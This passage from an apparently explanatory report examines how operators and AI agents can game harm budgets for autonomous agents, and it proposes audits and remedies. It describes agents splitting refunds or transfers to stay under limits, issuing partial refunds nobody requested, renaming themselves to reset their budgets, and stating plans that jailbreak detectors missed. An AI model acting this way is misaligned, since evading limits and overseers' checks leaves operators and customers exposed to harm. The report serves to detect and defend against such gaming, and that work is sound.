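The proof doesn't cover splitting across boundaries. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of an operator who spreads $1,000 of refunds over ten new sessions or accounts. In each one, the first $100 is free and every further dollar is charged at 50 cents. The operator would be charged $450 for using one account but pays nothing by using ten. Chen's remedy is to pool all accounts under common control and charge 50 cents for every dollar, or $500 in total. Pooling alone restores the $450 charge, and removing the free allowance adds $50. The remedy still requires someone to find out who controls each account.

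#### Evidence that people and agents do this

Officials also adjust amounts to fit thresholds. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), by Palguta and Pertold, examines a Czech policy that let officials choose who could bid for public contracts below certain values. Contracts bunched just below those values, and the policy also made contracts more likely to go to firms with hidden owners.

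Banks face a similar problem with money laundering. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, includes an attack where the agent splits a large transfer into smaller ones to avoid a reporting threshold. The attack's inclusion doesn't show how often agents would split transfers in normal use.

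*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) provides a small piece of direct evidence. The researchers work for Skilder, which sells software that controls which tools an agent can use. In one test, a customer asked for a $1,200 refund, but the simulated system rejected any single refund above $500. The agent was supposed to pass the request to a person. No refund above the limit went through, but in nine of 60 runs the agent issued an unrequested partial refund within the limit.

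A partial refund isn't the same as paying the whole $1,200 in pieces, and the agent may have meant to help. But a limit on each call doesn't stop further payments. The 60 runs covered six models, so there were too few runs per model to tell which models are most likely to do this.

### Cheaper labels

An operator can also lower a charge without changing what the agent does. Chen calculates the toll by comparing an action with its safe default. For the $1,000 parts order, the default is to pass the order to a person. If the operator could name a $900 order as the default instead, most of the toll would disappear. Chen therefore fixes the default in the contract before anyone knows the toll.

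Some labels are simply false, like those on the final transfers that passed as refundable in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation.

An operator could benefit from a model whose requests the software can't read if the system replaces each unreadable request with a harmless default and charges nothing for it. In Chen's tests, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid requests in all six runs of a pilot, and its failure rate in a larger test was about 36%. The average reserve for a readable request was about $7,131, roughly five times the $1,350 loss it covered.

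Chen then compares two operators, assuming that a successful step is worth $1,350 and a failed one costs the operator $500. After the charge, the operator of a reliable model is about $5,782 worse off per step, while the operator of a model that always fails is $500 worse off. A fee of about $5,282 for each unreadable request would remove the second operator's advantage.

Neither operator would stay in business on those terms, and the comparison treats the whole reserve as a cost to the operator. The example is most useful as a warning about overcharging, because even a broken model can appear to save money when charges are five times the loss.

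### Uncounted harm and new identities

An agent's harm can move to a category that the ledger doesn't count. Suppose the ledger charges for each outside recipient of an email, but not for sharing a file by public link. An agent told to conserve its budget may start sharing links, which anyone can forward.

Malhotra suggests checking whether an action's failures are visible. His team's agent is allowed to switch a skipped test back on, but not to skip one. If it wrongly switches a test on, the build fails and a person can easily reverse the change. If it wrongly skips a test, every check still passes while a bug moves toward release. A ledger based on reported failures would probably charge for the harmless mistake and miss the serious one. His team leaves skipping to the engineer on duty, which takes up some of that engineer's time.

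An agent that can choose its own name can get a fresh budget by renaming itself. In Malhotra's example, "Sachin" uses up its budget and comes back as "Sachin two". Software outside the agent should therefore assign its identity, and any jobs the agent starts should inherit that identity.

Telling the agent not to do these things helps but isn't enough. Malhotra reports that one sentence of guidance in an instruction file works about 80% of the time.

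### Using up the limit

People can also start to treat a limit as an allowance they are entitled to use. The day-care studies raised a related worry, that charging for harm may make it seem permitted.

The best evidence on expiring budgets concerns money. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) analysed US federal procurement, where budgets expire at the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks, or about 9% of the year's total, compared with 2% if spending had been even.

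Year-end information technology projects had substantially lower quality ratings, which suggests that agencies spent some of the money on projects they would otherwise have rejected. This rush alone would not be evidence of waste, since a careful agency might hold money back for emergencies and spend it at the end of the year.

Unused harm budget has value to an operator with a backlog, even though nobody wants the harm for its own sake. A manager with $300 left on Sunday evening might tell the refund agent to approve doubtful cases before the budget resets. Parkinson and colleagues argue that leaving such decisions to the agent stops people from spending the budget tactically in this way.

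#### What agents do when they know their budget

Most research on budget-aware agents concerns running costs. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), web-search agents that could see their remaining budget chose different strategies with large and small budgets and divided their calls more deliberately among tools. In one example, an agent without this information used up its resources on direct searches and failed to find the answer.

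*AllocBench* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that search agents did no better with a larger allowance of tool calls because they had little awareness of the budget.

A search agent can sensibly use spare budget to check an answer again, whereas an agent with a harm budget should leave the remainder unused unless the task needs it. Results from search agents show that a visible budget can change what an agent does, but not whether a visible harm budget would make it more or less careful.

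Agents are also bad at predicting how much budget a task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models an unlimited budget for puzzles, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to a given step and asked the same model how much more budget it would need. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible.

In all four settings, all five models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still put the chance of success above 70% after using 60% of the budget. Task performance correlated only weakly with estimation accuracy, at about 0.35.

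The warehouse is the closest of the four to a consequence budget, because the agent committed money, time and storage space. There, the best model's range contained the true figure 50% of the time, compared with 17% for the two worst models. An agent with forecasts this unreliable could easily start a job that its harm budget won't cover and have to stop halfway. The software should therefore reserve enough budget for the whole job, or for reversing it, instead of relying on the agent's forecast.

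In tests by Lin and colleagues, stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That may be a good trade for saving tokens, but they didn't measure its effect on harm.

None of these studies gave agents a harm budget and counted how often they split actions, chose labels that used less of the budget, or rushed to act before a reset. A firm could run a simple version itself by giving an agent the same refund requests under thresholds of $300 and $500, showing the threshold in half the runs, and comparing the sizes of the refunds.

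### Prices that fall a little at a time

Complaints about blocked refunds can also push charges down. Suppose the shop responds by cutting its refund charges by 10% every quarter. No single cut would look reckless, but after eight quarters the charges are at 43% of their original level, and a $900 limit allows as much harm as a $2,090 limit did at the start.

The shop can detect this by choosing 50 typical actions and recalculating their charges every quarter. If the total has fallen, somebody should have loss data to justify the drop. Requiring that data means that an action with too high a charge will stay blocked for longer while staff collect it.

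### Four checks and their limits

The table gives a sign of each failure, a remedy and what the remedy costs.

| Failure | Sign in the records | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Many actions just below a threshold | Charge the running total for each customer or task | Honest customers with several orders reach the limit sooner |
| Cheaper label | One type of action loses far more than its charges | Take the type from the tool's registered definition | Somebody has to keep the register accurate |
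| Uncounted harm | Incidents with no charge | Add a charge, or require approval | More interruptions |
| New identity | A new account takes over an old one's work | Assign identities outside the agent | Every call must pass through extra software |
| Using up the limit | Totals settle just below the limit in busy and quiet weeks | Hide the remaining budget from the agent | The agent plans less well |
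| Rush before a reset | Charges rise at the end of the period | Use a rolling period, or carry over some unused budget | Extra records for a rolling period, or more harm in one week after a carry-over |
| Low prices | Charges fall without new loss data | Require evidence for each cut | Overpriced actions stay blocked for longer |

#### Look for bunching

The shop can start by counting refunds by size. Suppose in one month the agent issues 24 refunds of $461 to $480, 71 of $481 to $500, and 4 of $501 to $520. Without the threshold, the middle band would probably contain about 20, so about 50 refunds need an explanation. Prices such as $499 also cause clusters, so the shop should compare these counts with those from before the threshold existed. It should also add up the refunds for each order, because five $300 refunds on one order wouldn't show up in this count.

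Reading the agent's reasoning is a weaker check. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tested detectors on agents that spend money. One detector, garak, looks for jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions). It gave zero to a stated plan to split a payment into three to stay under a limit. A language model judge gave the same plan 0.95 out of 1.

But the judge caught only 26% of fraud on average and wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest activity. If 100 of 10,000 payments were fraudulent, it would catch 26 of them and flag about 1,317 honest ones. A simpler detector that matched patterns in the text caught 20% with no false alarms. The judge did especially badly when the reasoning sounded innocent but the payment contradicted it.

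#### Compare charges with later losses

For each type of action, the shop can divide the losses by the charges. A ratio well above 1 means the charges are too low. If losses are rare, though, the ratio is unreliable until the shop has recorded many actions. In the parts example, 400 orders have total charges of $4,200, but even with correct charges the losses could easily range from $1,300 to $7,100. The shop would need about 4,700 orders to estimate the average loss to within 20%.

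Checking the figures behind the charge can reveal some errors much sooner. For example, the supplier's higher return fee would appear on the first invoice for a return. This takes more staff time than calculating one ratio, because someone has to keep a list of the assumptions and check each one.

#### Search outside the ledger

To find harms the ledger leaves out, the shop has to look at complaints, legal claims and reports from colleagues, then check whether the ledger has a charge for the action behind each incident. Suppose the shop finds 20 incidents and the ledger has a charge for only 12 of the actions responsible. The ledger then appears to miss about 40% of harmful actions, although with so few incidents the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. It may well be higher still, because the incidents people report are probably also the ones the ledger is most likely to include.

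Each kind of harm the budget misses needs a charge, a separate limit or a rule that a person must approve the action. Adding all of these controls would gradually make the agent less useful, so the shop should begin with the incidents that did the most damage.

#### Audit at random

Some failures leave no pattern and no complaint, so a person should also check a random sample of actions, including those with no charge. If the agent issues 1,000 refunds a week and each check takes 15 minutes, checking a 5% sample takes 12.5 hours a week. If 40 refunds in a year are improper, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one is improper, the chance is 5%. The shop can add extra checks on large or suspicious refunds, but it should keep part of the sample random, because an operator who learns what the auditors look for can avoid it.

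An audit deters an operator only if getting caught costs more than the expected gain. Chen gives the smallest sufficient penalty as

penalty = gain ÷ chance of detection

In Chen's example, an operator declares a reliable model but runs a worse one, saving $200 in charges. To deter this, the penalty must be at least $667 if the insurer has a 30% chance of noticing, and at least $4,000 if the chance is 5%. If the insurer has no chance of noticing, no penalty is large enough. The proof assumes that the operator weighs gains against penalties and uses the same model for the whole contract. Chen hasn't tested the formula on real operators.

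The formula doesn't apply to the agent, which faces no penalty. When an audit finds that an agent has split a refund, the shop has to change the charge, the limit or the agent's access.
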